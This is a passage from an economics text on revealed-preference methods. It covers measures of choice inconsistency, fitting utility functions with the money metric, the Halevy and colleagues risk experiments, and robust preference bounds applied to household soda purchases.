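Suppose a diner with 10 to spend can order soup or pasta, which cost 6 each, and nearly always orders soup. The pasta orders are mistakes, and the budget would have to shrink by 40% before soup became unaffordable. The table compares the effect of making the pasta orders rarer with the effect of moving the first purchase in the budget example past the weak cycle. The Houtman-Maks index is a share of choices in the first row and a number of purchases in the second.

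| Change in the data | Afriat index | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta falls from 1% of orders to 0.1% to none | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.01, 0.001, 0 |
| First bundle moves from (4.01, 3.98) to (4, 4) to (3.99, 4.02) | 0.0025, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The effect of mistakes on the Houtman-Maks index approaches zero as the mistakes become rarer, but not as the possible savings become smaller. The reverse is true of the Afriat index.

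On finite menus, an index can be both continuous and accurate. The Swaps index is an example, and both properties are among the axioms that characterise it. The impossibility proof fails there because the consistent datasets form a closed set. In any convergent sequence of consistent datasets, one ranking must explain infinitely many of the datasets, because there are only finitely many rankings. Any choice that occurs in the limit also occurs in all datasets far enough along the sequence, so the same ranking explains the limit.

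A finite menu also has no bundles just below another one. Budget sets do, and when Apesteguia and Ballester extend the Swaps index to them, they replace the minimum in its definition with an infimum. In their worked example, they find the value of the index from the limit of an indifference curve.

The kind of continuity a researcher needs depends on which errors are likely. If the researcher observes repeated choices from the same few menus, the frequencies are uncertain because the sample is finite. But continuity in frequencies helps little if the researcher observes each budget once and the recorded quantities are imprecise.

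### Classes of utility functions without the problem

Closedness is the whole story for budgets too. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any set of continuous utility functions, the following are equivalent:

1. For each number of observations, the datasets that some function in the set can rationalise form a closed set.
2. Some index is both continuous and accurate for these functions.
3. Some accurate loss always has a minimiser among these functions, and its index is continuous and accurate.

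The third statement clearly implies the second, and the second implies the first by the argument about limits at the start of this section. To show that the first implies the third, Chen and colleagues construct a loss that measures how far the prices and quantities would have to move to reach a dataset that U rationalises. The index is then the distance from the data to the closed set of all rationalisable datasets. This distance varies continuously with the data and is zero only in the set, and the set always contains a point nearest to the data. Any function that rationalises this nearest point minimises the loss.

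Narrowing the set of functions may not ensure that a best-fitting one exists. By Afriat's theorem, concave well-behaved functions can rationalise exactly the same purchase datasets as well-behaved functions in general, so requiring concavity changes nothing. Requiring strict concavity does not help either, because strictly concave functions can rationalise every consistent dataset in the sequence that approaches (4, 4).

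Homothetic functions avoid this problem because their rankings don't change when all bundles are scaled by the same factor. As shown earlier, any function with an Afriat loss of at most 0.01 must rank (4, 4) at least as high as (2.9, 5.9), and (2, 5) at least as high as (3.96, 3.96). If the function is homothetic, scaling the first pair down by 1% means that it must also rank (3.96, 3.96) at least as high as (2.87, 5.84). It must then rank (2, 5) at least as high as (2.87, 5.84), which has more of both goods. This is a contradiction, so no homothetic function has an Afriat loss of 0.01 or less.

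A homothetic function can rationalise a dataset if and only if the product of the cost ratios around every cycle of purchases is at least 1. Because this inequality is weak and the ratios change continuously with the bundles, the set of rationalisable datasets is closed. With (2, 5) as the second purchase, the first cost ratio is 0.75, so the second must be at least 4/3. The first bundle must therefore cost at least 16 at prices (1, 2). On its budget line, it reaches this cost at about (2.67, 6.67), which contains the two goods in the same proportions as (2, 5). Unlike (4, 4) in the general case, this boundary point is rationalisable, for example by the homothetic function that assigns each bundle (a, b) the smaller of (2a + b)/9 and (a + 2b)/12.

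The running example now has a best fit. Under the least-squares loss with equal weights, the nearest purchases that a homothetic function can rationalise are about (3.78, 4.43) and (3.59, 4.20). Both contain about 1.17 units of good 2 for each unit of good 1. A homothetic function attains the minimum loss of about 5.72. The Afriat loss also has a homothetic minimiser, the smaller of 2a + b and 0.926(a + 2b), which gives a loss of about 0.19.

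The best homothetic fit has a least-squares loss more than four times the infimum over all well-behaved functions, which is only 1.25. Homothetic preferences also imply that a person who becomes richer, with prices unchanged, can keep dividing spending between goods in the same proportions. This describes food poorly, because richer households usually spend a smaller share of their income on it. A researcher should adopt the restriction because it is plausible for the goods in question, not merely because it guarantees a minimiser.

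The other main case is concave expected utility, which suits portfolio experiments. Each good is an asset that pays out in one state of the world. The utility of a bundle is the expected value of u(q), where q is the payout in the state that occurs and u is continuous, increasing and concave. Chen and colleagues show that the rationalisable datasets form a closed set whether the analyst knows the probabilities or must infer them from the choices. The tests again consist of weak inequalities, now between products of prices.

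With two equally likely states, the simplest of these inequalities requires that a person never buy more of the more expensive asset. At prices (1, 2), the purchase (2, 5) violates this inequality by itself. On the same budget line, (4.02, 3.99) satisfies it, as does the limit (4, 4), but (3.98, 4.01) violates it.

The limit, (4, 4), can be rationalised only because u may have a kink. A person who buys equal amounts when one asset costs twice as much must lose at least twice as much utility from a small reduction below 4 as they gain from an equal increase above it. If u also had to be smooth, no allowed function would rationalise (4, 4) at these prices, though smooth functions would still rationalise every purchase on the line with slightly more of the cheaper asset. The set would no longer be closed, and accuracy and continuity would conflict again.

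## Fitting utility functions with few parameters

Most applied work narrows the search much further, to a *parametric family*, a formula with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. Afriat's construction needs two parameters for every purchase, uₜ and λₜ, so 50 purchases require 100 numbers, none of which measures how much the person dislikes risk. Halevy and colleagues liken this to overfitting in statistics. A formula with one parameter for risk aversion gives an estimate that researchers can interpret and compare between people.

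Instead of fitting one function, one can bound the person's indifference curves, as Varian did in 1982. But Varian's bounds require consistent choices and convex preferences, and Halevy and colleagues describe the bounds that remain without convexity as weak.

Restricting the search to a parametric family usually ensures that a best-fitting function exists. Chen and colleagues point out that Halevy and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing minimiser this way. But a formula with few parameters can rarely explain every choice, so the fitted loss reflects the formula's misspecification as well as the person's inconsistency.

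### The money metric, one purchase at a time

To score a candidate function U, Halevy and colleagues use the money metric, which Varian had proposed for this purpose in 1990. For the purchase at observation t, it is

m(qₜ, pₜ, U) = the lowest value of pₜ·y over all bundles y with U(y) ≥ U(qₜ).

Let vₜ be the least the consumer could have spent in observation t to do as well according to U, divided by the amount they actually spent. This number is between 0 and 1. If vₜ is 0.9, the consumer could have done as well for 10% less. The *money metric loss* of U is f(v₁, …, v_T), where f is the aggregator.

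The analyst can calculate each vₜ from U and the purchase at t alone. It is the highest efficiency level at which U rationalises that purchase. Every bundle costing less than vₜ times the amount spent is worse than qₜ, and by continuity a bundle costing exactly that much is no better. At any higher level, the consumer could afford more than the cheapest bundle as good as qₜ, and so could afford a strictly better one. The money metric loss of U therefore equals its Varian loss.

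Treating purchases separately still accounts for chains of revealed preferences, because a U that respects every direct comparison also respects the chains: the order of utilities is transitive. The hard part of computing the Varian index is finding levels that some utility function can satisfy together, and here the analyst already has the function.

Take the family of Cobb-Douglas functions, U(a, b) = a^α b^(1−α), in which the consumer spends a fixed share α of every budget on good 1. If the consumer actually spent a share s on good 1, then

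v = (s/α)^α × ((1 − s)/(1 − α))^(1−α).

In the running example, the shares are 0.75 on the first trip and about 0.17 on the second. The table uses the sum aggregator.

| α | Cost of matching (4.5, 3) | Cost of matching (2, 5) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 5.65 | 12.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.43 | 9.53 | 9.91 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 12.00 | 5.25 | 0.56 |

The best fit is α ≈ 0.43. Like the Varian repair, it ranks (4.5, 3) above (2, 5), but it implies that both purchases were mistakes.

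### Splitting the loss

The main theorem of Halevy and colleagues is that, for every dataset and every aggregator, the Varian index equals the infimum of the money metric loss over all continuous, locally non-satiated and *acceptable* utility functions. A utility function is acceptable if no bundle is worse than having nothing.

The proof has two halves:

- Any function in this class rationalises the data at its own levels v₁, …, v_T. The data therefore satisfy GARP at those levels, so the function's loss cannot be below the Varian index.
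- Take any efficiency levels at which the data satisfy GARP. By the extended version of Afriat's theorem, some function in the class rationalises the data at those levels. Its own levels are at least as high, so its loss is no greater than the value of f at the levels we started with. The infimum therefore cannot exceed the Varian index.

A parametric family is a subset of this class, so its lowest loss is at least the Varian index. This gives the split

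lowest loss in the family = Varian index + misspecification,

where misspecification is whatever the family adds to the Varian index. For the Cobb-Douglas family in the running example, the loss of 0.38 consists of 0.125 for inconsistency and about 0.255 for misspecification.

The analyst can divide the second part further by using nested families. Cobb-Douglas functions are homothetic, and the lowest loss over all homothetic functions in this example is about 0.344. Requiring homothetic preferences therefore adds about 0.219 to the loss, and requiring the Cobb-Douglas formula adds only another 0.036. A more flexible homothetic formula would improve the fit only slightly.

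The Varian index is the same for every family of utility functions, so minimising the total loss also minimises misspecification. Computing the index is NP-hard, but an analyst who wants only the best parameters doesn't need to do it. The index is needed only to split the loss into inconsistency and misspecification afterwards.

A weakness of the split is that it counts an error as inconsistency only if the error helps to violate GARP. Suppose a consumer has Cobb-Douglas preferences with α = 0.5, but mistakenly spends 45% of one budget and 55% of the other on good 1. At the prices of the running example, these purchases satisfy GARP. The best-fitting function is the true one, with a loss of about 0.01, and the split attributes all of this loss to misspecification even though the family is correct. When there are few purchases, or the budgets rarely cross, the loss attributed to misspecification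 can include a good deal of carelessness.

### Disappointment aversion

Halevy and colleagues applied the method to Choi and colleagues' portfolio experiment, using the treatment with equally likely states. A portfolio (x₁, x₂) pays x₁ in one state and x₂ in the other.

They fitted a model of *disappointment aversion* that Faruk Gul proposed in 1991. With two equally likely states, the utility of a portfolio is

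U(x₁, x₂) = γ w(larger payout) + (1 − γ) w(smaller payout), where γ = 1/(2 + β).

The parameter β must be greater than −1. If β is zero, both payouts have a weight of one half and the model reduces to expected utility. If β is positive, the larger payout gets less than half the weight, such as one third when β = 1. If β is negative, the larger payout gets more than half, which Gul calls elation seeking.

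The function w gives the utility of a payout z. In the main version, w(z) is z^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ) with ρ ≥ 0, or the logarithm of z when ρ = 1. A higher ρ means more aversion to risk. Economists call this form constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) because attitudes to a gamble do not change when all its payouts are multiplied by the same factor.

The sign of β matters most for portfolios that pay nearly the same in both states. A person with positive β holds equal amounts of the two assets unless one costs more than 1 + β times as much as the other. A person with negative β is *locally risk seeking*, which means they prefer some small fair gambles to receiving the gamble's average payout for certain. This person has non-convex preferences and never chooses equal amounts from a budget line, even when the assets cost the same.

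Even with few parameters, a best fit may not exist. As before, no smooth expected-utility function rationalises the purchase (4, 4) at prices (1, 2). With the CRRA form, the implied waste is 5.7% at ρ = 1 and 0.6% at ρ = 10, and it keeps falling as ρ rises but never reaches zero. Letting β vary solves the problem here, because any β of 1 or more rationalises the purchase. Alternatively, the analyst can cap ρ, because a continuous loss always has a minimum over a closed and bounded range of parameters.

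### A consistent subject and an inconsistent one

Two of the subjects show why the analyst should separate consistency from fit. The loss is the square root of the mean of (1 − vₜ)², so it is close to the average share of the budget wasted but gives more weight to large mistakes.

| Subject | β | ρ | Loss | Inconsistency | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | −0.509 | 0.968 | 0.1322 | 0 | 0.1322 |
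| 209 | 0.164 | 0.352 | 0.0563 | 0.0288 | 0.0275 |

Subject 320 satisfies GARP, so some well-behaved utility function explains all 50 choices. But no function in the disappointment-aversion family comes close to explaining them. The best-fitting one gives the larger payout about two thirds of the weight and still implies waste of about 13%.

Subject 209 violates GARP 114 times, yet the family describes this person's choices much better than subject 320's. The total loss is less than half as large, and about half of it would remain under any utility function. A researcher who dropped inconsistent subjects before fitting the family would discard subject 209 and keep subject 320, whose choices it describes badly.

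Halevy and colleagues left 9 of the 47 subjects out of this analysis because they could not compute the Varian index reliably for them. The approximation used for these subjects overstates inconsistency and therefore understates misspecification, but it does not affect the fitted parameters.

They also fitted the same family by minimising the distance between predicted and chosen portfolios. They call this non-linear least squares, although their printed formula adds up the distances without squaring them. The two methods often gave different estimates. When the least-squares β was positive, the money-metric β usually was too, though the values could differ considerably. When the least-squares β was negative, the two estimates had no clear relation. Least squares also produced more extreme values, with β below −0.9 or above 1.3 for 11 subjects, compared with one subject under the money metric.

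Each method fits best by its own loss, so finding out which is better requires choices that neither method used in fitting.

### Predicting new choices

Halevy and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with 203 subjects at the University of British Columbia in 2014 and 2015. *Parametric Recovery Methods* (Halevy and Zrill, 2016) presents the approach as a general way to compare fitting methods.

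In the first part, each subject chose portfolios from 22 budget lines. About 45% of the subjects satisfied GARP. The budget lines crossed often enough that none of 1,000 simulated random choosers did. While the subject was still at the computer, software fitted the disappointment-aversion family to those choices by both methods.

In the second part, each subject made nine choices between a risky portfolio and a certain payment. The software built each pair so that the two fitted functions predicted opposite choices. For example, suppose a portfolio pays 32 or 58 tokens with equal chances, and it is worth 42 certain tokens under the first function and 44 under the second. If the alternative is 43 certain tokens, the first function predicts that the subject will take the certain payment, and the second predicts that the subject will take the portfolio.

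If either method had given a negative β, the software used a different rule for six of the nine pairs. It looked for a gamble that one function valued above its average payout and the other valued below it, and offered the average payout as the alternative. These choices also showed directly whether the subject was risk seeking.

Subjects did not know that their earlier choices determined the pairs. At the end, the experimenters paid them for one of the 31 choices, selected at random, at one Canadian dollar for every two tokens.

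The table shows how often the money metric predicted correctly. A method counts as decisively better for a subject if it predicted at least seven of the nine choices correctly. The 53 subjects in the second-to-last row include the 29 in the last row.

| Subjects | Number | Correct predictions by the money metric | Money metric decisively better | Least squares decisively better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
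| All | 203 | 986 of 1,827 (54.0%) | 61 | 42 |
| β at least zero by both methods | 150 | 706 of 1,350 (52.3%) | 38 | 30 |
| β negative by at least one method | 53 | 280 of 477 (58.7%) | 23 | 12 |
| β negative by both methods | 29 | 163 of 261 (62.5%) | 15 | 5 |

The money metric's overall advantage is modest. Least squares was right in the other 46% of choices, and the comparison used only choices on which the methods disagreed. The difference in accuracy would be smaller on ordinary choices, where the methods often agree. Excluding the 29 subjects for whom both methods inferred local risk seeking, the money metric was right in 52.6% of choices.

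The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Halevy and colleagues calculate that if every prediction were a coin toss, the money metric would do this well only about 4 times in 10,000. But the nine predictions for each subject are not independent, because they concern the same person's choices and come from the same two fitted functions. One method was decisively better for 103 subjects, whereas independent coin tosses would have produced about 36 such subjects. Comparing subjects instead of choices avoids this problem. If each method were equally likely to win, the money metric would win at least 61 of the 103 decisive cases about 4% of the time. Also counting equally large leads for least squares raises the probability to nearly 8%.

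The gap is small partly because the two options in many pairs were nearly equal in value. When neither method gave a negative β, the software accepted a pair once the two functions' valuations of the gamble differed by one token, and it lowered this threshold if it could not find such a gamble. The certain payment was halfway between the two valuations, so under each function the predicted choice might be worth only half a token, or 25 cents, more than the alternative. Even a subject whose preferences matched one function exactly could easily choose the option that function didn't predict. However, removing the closest pairs and two very inconsistent subjects left the overall figure at 54.0%.

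### Why local risk seeking separates the methods

The gap was largest among subjects who appeared to be locally risk seeking, because choices from budget lines reveal little about how such people rank portfolios with nearly equal payouts. If they choose optimally, they never pick these portfolios, so many functions can explain their observed choices about equally well but imply different rankings of the portfolios they never choose. The certain payments in the second part of the experiment were portfolios of this kind.

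Halevy and colleagues illustrate this with a simple rule. A person secures 10 tokens in each state and bets the rest of the budget on the cheaper asset, unless the price difference is extreme. For such choices, the money metric gives β = −0.24 and ρ = 0.40, while least squares gives β = −0.91 and ρ = 1.55. The larger payout has a weight of 57% under the money metric estimates and 92% under the least-squares estimates.

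A gamble that pays 15 or 85 tokens with equal chances is worth about 49 tokens under the function fitted by the money metric, slightly less than its average payout of 50, and about 68 under the function fitted by least squares. A value of 68 implies a strong taste for gambling, which the rule gives no reason to expect, since the person always secured 10 tokens first.

Least squares produces these extreme parameters because it minimises the distance between the predicted and chosen portfolios. A low β moves the prediction away from equal payouts, and a high ρ keeps it from reaching a corner, where one payout is zero. Both are less necessary under the money metric, since a portfolio far from the predicted one implies little waste if indifference curves are nearly straight. Halevy and colleagues informally summarise the contrast as "closer is better" for least squares and "smoother is better"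 for the money metric.

Corner choices add to the difference. If ρ is 1 or more, a portfolio that pays nothing in one state is as bad as no portfolio. Suppose the person has 90 to spend at prices (1, 5) and puts everything into the cheaper asset. The function fitted by least squares predicts about (65, 5), which is 25 tokens away from (90, 0), but it implies that the person wasted the entire budget. The function fitted by the money metric predicts about (86, 0.8) and implies waste of only 3%. One such choice can therefore rule out a high ρ under the money metric, but it counts as only a moderate error under least squares.

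The estimates in the new experiment follow the same pattern. Among subjects with a negative β, the median ρ was about 4.1 by least squares and 0.8 by the money metric. For 21 of the 29 subjects in the last row of the table, least squares also gave the more negative β.

This supports the money metric for people whose preferences are not convex, but the evidence comes from 29 people and one family of functions. It also covers only the version of least squares that measures distance in tokens. A version based on budget shares would weight the errors differently and might have done better.

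### Choosing between models

An analyst can also use the loss to choose between formulas. The part of the loss due to inconsistency is the same for every formula, so the formula with the lower loss has less misspecification. This holds even if neither formula is a special case of the other.

Halevy and colleagues compared the CRRA form of w with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which w(z) = −e^(−Az). Under CARA, a person's attitude to a gamble does not change when every payout rises by the same number of tokens. CRRA had the lower loss for 145 of the 203 subjects in the new experiment and for 38 of the 47 in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Both versions have two parameters, so neither is more flexible.

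Comparing the full model with expected utility is less straightforward, because expected utility is the special case with β = 0 and so can never have a lower loss. Halevy and colleagues consider expected utility adequate if fixing β at zero raises misspecification by no more than 10%. For subject 209, whose misspecification was 0.0275, this allows the total loss to rise from 0.0563 to about 0.059. With the CRRA form, expected utility met this standard for 80 of 196 subjects in the new experiment and 11 of 34 in the older one. The 10% cutoff is a judgement, not a statistical test. Halevy and colleagues also refitted the model to resampled choices, but they do not treat the resulting ranges as confidence intervals because they have no proof that this would be valid.

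In the new experiment, misspecification was at most 5% for 136 of the 200 subjects with a usable Varian index, and it made up more than 90% of the loss for 149 of the 200. Halevy and colleagues conclude that misspecification matters more than inconsistency. But 92 of the 200 subjects satisfied GARP, so any loss they had was misspecification by definition. Among the other 108, misspecification made up more than 90% of the loss for only about half. Some of the measured misspecification may also reflect slips too small to violate GARP.

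A high loss for the CRRA version could mean that disappointment aversion is wrong, or only that the formula for w is wrong. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, avoid this ambiguity by testing models of risky choice without specifying a formula for w. Their *lattice method* covers a broad class of models, including expected utility and disappointment aversion, and can allow for risk seeking. It uses the Afriat index to measure how far the choices depart from a model. Any misfit beyond the person's basic inconsistency then comes from the model itself.

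When the data include compensation amounts, Caradonna's regression method can measure how much a single assumption worsens the fit. Caradonna does this for ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles with unknown odds.

### Simple formulas and later comparisons

Halevy and colleagues' method needs choices from budget lines. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) takes a similar approach to choices between two alternatives. Its method selects the preference that disagrees least with those choices, measuring disagreement by a version of the distance between rankings that Kemeny proposed for voting. It does not require a parametric family, but it also does not divide the loss into inconsistency and misspecification.

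Misspecification harms prediction less than its share of the loss might suggest. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, used another two-part experiment to compare a popular parametric model of risky choice with bounds on indifference curves that assume no formula. The parametric model predicted nearly as well as the bounds, whose predictive success Zrill treated as an approximate upper limit. A formula can therefore misrank some bundles that a person passed over and still predict most of their new choices between risky options.

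## Comparing bundles when no single utility function fits best

A parametric family supplies a fitted function by assuming most of its shape in advance. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, the source of the earlier results on missing minimisers, describes an alternative in which the analyst allows every well-behaved utility function, accepts that the loss may have no minimiser, and looks for comparisons between bundles on which all close-fitting functions agree.

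### Agreement among close-fitting functions

Given a loss function Q and a dataset D, a bundle x is *robustly preferred* to a bundle y if there is an admitted utility function Ũ such that

U(x) ≥ U(y) for every admitted U with Q(U; D) ≤ Q(Ũ; D).

Every function that meets the standard of fit set by Ũ gives x at least as much utility as y. The standard can be as strict as the pair requires, provided that some function meets it, so the analyst doesn't have to fix a tolerance in advance.

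If the loss has minimisers, the strictest standard is to let Ũ be one of them, so that only minimisers qualify. Any looser standard also admits the minimisers, so it cannot produce agreement where they disagree. Robust preference then means that all minimisers agree on the preference. This equivalence always holds for the Houtman-Maks loss, because it has a minimiser for every dataset.

When the data satisfy GARP, the minimisers are the functions that rationalise them. Chambers and Echenique study welfare comparisons of this kind in *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021), including comparisons between bundles the person never bought. They say one bundle *strictly bests* another if the revealed preferences linking them include a strict one. Every increasing, concave utility function that rationalises the data then ranks the first bundle higher. Robust preference extends this reasoning to people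 who violate GARP.

Robust preference is transitive. If x is robustly preferred to y by one standard of fit and y to z by another, every function that meets the stricter standard meets both, so it ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z. But the relation is incomplete, because functions with losses arbitrarily close to the infimum can rank a pair differently. The analyst must then leave the pair unranked rather than conclude that the person is indifferent, which would require a robust preference in both directions.

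### Finding the comparisons under the Afriat loss

For the Afriat loss, the analyst can find every robust preference without examining any utility functions:

1. Find the critical efficiency e*, as for the Afriat index.
2. For each purchase, keep the comparison with every bundle that would have cost less than e* times the amount spent, whether or not the consumer ever bought that bundle. If the data satisfy GARP at e* itself, also keep the bundles that would have cost exactly that much.
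3. Add the rule that more is better: a bundle ranks at least as high as any other that has no more of any good.
4. Take the transitive closure, which links these comparisons into chains.

One bundle is robustly preferred to another exactly when a chain leads from the first to the second. Every function that fits well enough agrees with each link, and therefore with the whole chain. For the converse, suppose no chain leads from x to y, and add an imaginary choice of y when a bundle with slightly more of everything than x was available. This choice contradicts none of the comparisons that remain, so some function that fits just as well ranks y strictly above x.

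In the running example, the consumer bought (4.5, 3) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. The critical efficiency is 0.875 and the data fail GARP at that level, so for each purchase we keep only the comparisons with bundles that would have cost less than 10.5 at the same prices. The table compares four other bundles with (4.5, 3).

| Other bundle | Cost at (2, 1) | Cost at (1, 2) | Robustly preferred bundle |
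|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 9 | 12 | (4.5, 3) |
| (6, 2) | 14 | 10 | (4.5, 3) |
| (3, 5) | 11 | 13 | Neither |
| (5, 3.5) | 13.5 | 12 | (5, 3.5) |

The consumer could not have afforded (6, 2) on the first trip, but a chain runs from (4.5, 3) to (2, 5) to (6, 2). The bundle (3, 5) would have cost 11 on that trip, so the reduced budget no longer covers it.

How closely a function must fit for a comparison to hold differs from pair to pair. Every function with an Afriat loss of at most 0.25 ranks (4.5, 3) at least as high as (2, 5), but the comparison with (6, 2) requires a loss of at most about 0.167. Some comparisons hold only for functions extremely close to the infimum of 0.125, which have the implausibly abrupt drops in utility described earlier. For example, the procedure ranks (4.5, 3) above (2, 5), but it ranks (2, 5) above (4.49, 2.99), which would have cost 10.47 on the second trip.

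The procedure also ranks (2, 5) above bundles even closer to (4.5, 3), as long as they have less of both goods than (4.5, 3) does. No continuous function can satisfy all these comparisons, although for any finite list of them, some well-behaved function satisfies the whole list. "Robust" therefore means only that the choice among close-fitting functions doesn't matter. An analyst who wants more than this can set a fixed standard, such as a loss of 0.15. That standard keeps (4.5, 3) above both (2, 5) and (6, 2) but drops the comparison between (2, 5) and (4.49, 2.99).

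Exact ties can lead to different conclusions under different losses. In the earlier symmetric example, the consumer bought (5, 2) and (2, 5), and both cost ratios were 0.75. The data satisfy GARP at an efficiency level of 0.75, so both comparisons remain, and all Afriat minimisers give the two bundles equal utility. With the Varian loss and the sum aggregator, cutting either budget by 25% works equally well, but the two repairs rank the bundles in opposite orders. An analyst would therefore report indifference under the Afriat loss and no ranking under the Varian loss.

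### Opposite rankings from the same purchases

An example in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* shows how much the choice of loss can matter. It starts with the weak cycle from earlier, where the first bundle is (4, 4) and the second is (2, 5). It then adds a third bundle, such as (2.5, 5.5), that has more of both goods than (2, 5) but would still have cost less than 12 on the first trip. The table shows which bundle of each pair is robustly preferred.

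| Loss | (4, 4) or (2, 5) | (4, 4) or (2.5, 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Least squares | Neither | (2.5, 5.5) |
| Houtman-Maks | Neither | Neither |

Under the Afriat loss, the critical efficiency is 1. The first purchase keeps its comparisons with all bundles that would have cost less than 12, including (2.5, 5.5) at 10.5. The second purchase loses only its comparisons with bundles that would have cost exactly 12, such as (4, 4). The Varian and Swaps losses give the same two rankings.

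A function with a least-squares loss close to zero predicts purchases very close to (4, 4) and (2, 5). The predicted second purchase must be at least as good as everything that cost 12 on the second trip, including (4, 4). The bundle (2.5, 5.5) has more of both goods than that prediction, so it ranks above (4, 4). A loss close to zero doesn't determine how (4, 4) and (2, 5) rank against each other, because the purchase actually made can be slightly better or much worse than the predicted one.

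The Houtman-Maks loss lets the analyst discard either purchase. Keeping the first puts (4, 4) above both other bundles, while keeping the second allows utility functions that put (4, 4) below both.

The Afriat and least-squares indices are both zero for these data, so the consumer is essentially consistent by either measure. But a policy that replaced (4, 4) with (2.5, 5.5) would harm the consumer according to one loss and help according to the other. More precise records would not necessarily settle which ranking is right. The analyst must decide whether the consumer ignored a negligible saving on the second trip or bought a bundle slightly different from the intended one on the first. If the least-squares ranking is right, the consumer wasted at least 12.5% of the first budget, even though the purchase was almost exactly the predicted one.

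### Compensating households for less soda

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* uses supermarket purchases to examine how much more of other drinks a household would have to consume to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The data come from the "Complete Journey" dataset of the market research firm dunnhumby, which covers about 2.6 million purchases by 2,500 American households over two years. The study combines all non-alcoholic drinks into two goods, soda and other drinks, and treats each two-week period as one observation.

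The final sample is the 267 households whose inconsistency indices appeared earlier. Only 6% of them satisfied GARP. Each household has 39 to 52 observations, and average spending every two weeks was $8.03 on soda and $14.35 on other drinks.

For each household, the starting point is the purchase with the median amount of soda. The alternative contains 25% less soda and k% more of the other drinks. Two values of k mark out what the data reveal:

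- The lower bound is the smallest increase at which the original bundle is no longer robustly preferred to the alternative.
- The upper bound is the smallest increase at which the alternative is robustly preferred to the original.

Between the two, close-fitting functions disagree. The table gives the results for the Varian loss with the sum aggregator.

| Position among households | Lower bound | Upper bound |
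|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5% | 29% |
| Median | 10% | 63% |
| 75th percentile | 23% | 144% |

The researchers calculated the percentiles of each bound separately, so the two numbers in each row may come from different households. At the average household's spending, the lost soda would cost about $2, a 10% increase in other drinks about $1.40, and a 63% increase about $9. With a 40% increase, about 10% of households still robustly prefer the original bundle and about 40% robustly prefer the alternative. For the other half, the data are not enough to tell which they prefer.

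The lower bound adds little to what we could learn from a single purchase. At average spending, a household that gave up a quarter of its soda would save $2, enough to buy 14% more of other drinks. Since the household could have made this exchange but didn't, its original bundle is revealed preferred to any bundle with a quarter less soda and a smaller increase in other drinks, unless the analyst has discarded that comparison. The typical lower bound of 10% is not far from 14%.

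The upper bound requires more evidence, because the household must have bought a bundle with at most three quarters of the median amount of soda, and a chain of surviving comparisons must rank that bundle above the original. The alternative is then robustly preferred once it contains at least as much of the other drinks as that bundle. If the household's only such purchase included a very large amount of juice, the upper bound is high even if a little juice would have been enough.

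### Why the Varian bounds are narrower

The three losses gave similar results for compensation, even though the Houtman-Maks index ranked the households' consistency quite differently from the other two. For the upper bounds on compensation, all the correlations between losses were above 0.90. For the lower bounds, the correlation was 0.996 between Afriat and Varian but only about 0.78 between Houtman-Maks and either of them.

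The widths differed more consistently. The researchers call one loss *sharper* than another for a household if the interval between its two bounds lies inside the other's and is not identical to it.

| Comparison | Share of households |
|---|---|
| Varian sharper than Afriat | 91.8% |
| Houtman-Maks sharper than Afriat | 74.2% |
| Varian sharper than Houtman-Maks | 19.9% |
| Houtman-Maks sharper than Varian | 1.9% |
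| Varian and Houtman-Maks identical | 76.8% |

All three losses must give identical bounds for the 6% of households that satisfied GARP, because there is nothing to discard. The Varian loss therefore gave sharper bounds than the Afriat loss for nearly every household that violated GARP.

The Afriat loss cuts every budget by the same proportion, so it discards comparisons even from purchases that contradict nothing, such as the fifth purchase in the five-purchase example. The Varian loss cuts only the budgets that must be cut to remove the contradictions. Its procedure is similar, but each purchase has its own efficiency level. If several sets of levels attain the lowest value of the aggregator, a chain must exist under every one of them. These sets are harder to find than a single critical efficiency, so the researchers used integer programming.

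The running example shows the effect on compensation. Let good 1 be soda and good 2 other drinks, and suppose the household also bought (3, 7) at prices (1, 1). This purchase cost 10 when (4.5, 3) would have cost 7.5, and it creates no new conflict. Cutting the soda in (4.5, 3) by a quarter leaves 3.375 units. The increase in other drinks then has the following bounds.

| Loss | Lower bound | Upper bound |
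|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 25% | 133% |
| Varian, sum aggregator | 75% | 133% |
| Houtman-Maks | 0% | 133% |

The Varian repair leaves the first budget at 12. With 3.375 units of soda, the household could then have bought up to 5.25 units of other drinks, 75% more than the 3 it chose, so the lower bound is 75%. The Afriat repair also reduces the first budget, to 10.5, although only the second needs to shrink, and this lowers the bound to 25%. The Houtman-Maks loss allows the analyst to discard the first purchase, which removes the bound. All three losses keep the ranking of (3, 7) above (4.5, 3), which determines the upper bound.

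In this example, the Houtman-Maks bounds are the widest because removing either of two purchases makes the remaining choices consistent. A household with about 44 observations usually has many purchases that are not in any of the smallest sets whose removal would do this, and those purchases keep their full budgets. This helps explain why the Houtman-Maks loss was sharper than the Afriat loss for most households and often matched the Varian loss.

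The researchers conclude that the Varian loss performs best, in the sense that it usually gives the narrowest bounds. But narrow bounds are useful only if the discarded comparisons are the mistaken ones. In the running example, the Varian loss yields a lower bound of 75% because it attributes the whole error to the second purchase. If the household made its mistake on the first trip instead, the wider Houtman-Maks interval is safer. The researchers did not check any of the bounds against further choices by the same households, whereas Halevy and colleagues did check their fitted functions this way.

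### How far the drinks data go

Even the Varian bounds, with a median range of 10% to 63%, are too wide for a health agency to tell whether a modest increase in juice would satisfy most households. They are wide partly because they allow every well-behaved utility function. If the household in the example above has convex preferences, any mixture of (4.5, 3) and (3, 7) is at least as good as (4.5, 3). One such mixture is (3.375, 6), so the upper bound falls from 133% to 100%. An analyst who finds convexity plausible for drinks could assume it to narrow the range, but might misjudge households that like to stick to one drink at a time.

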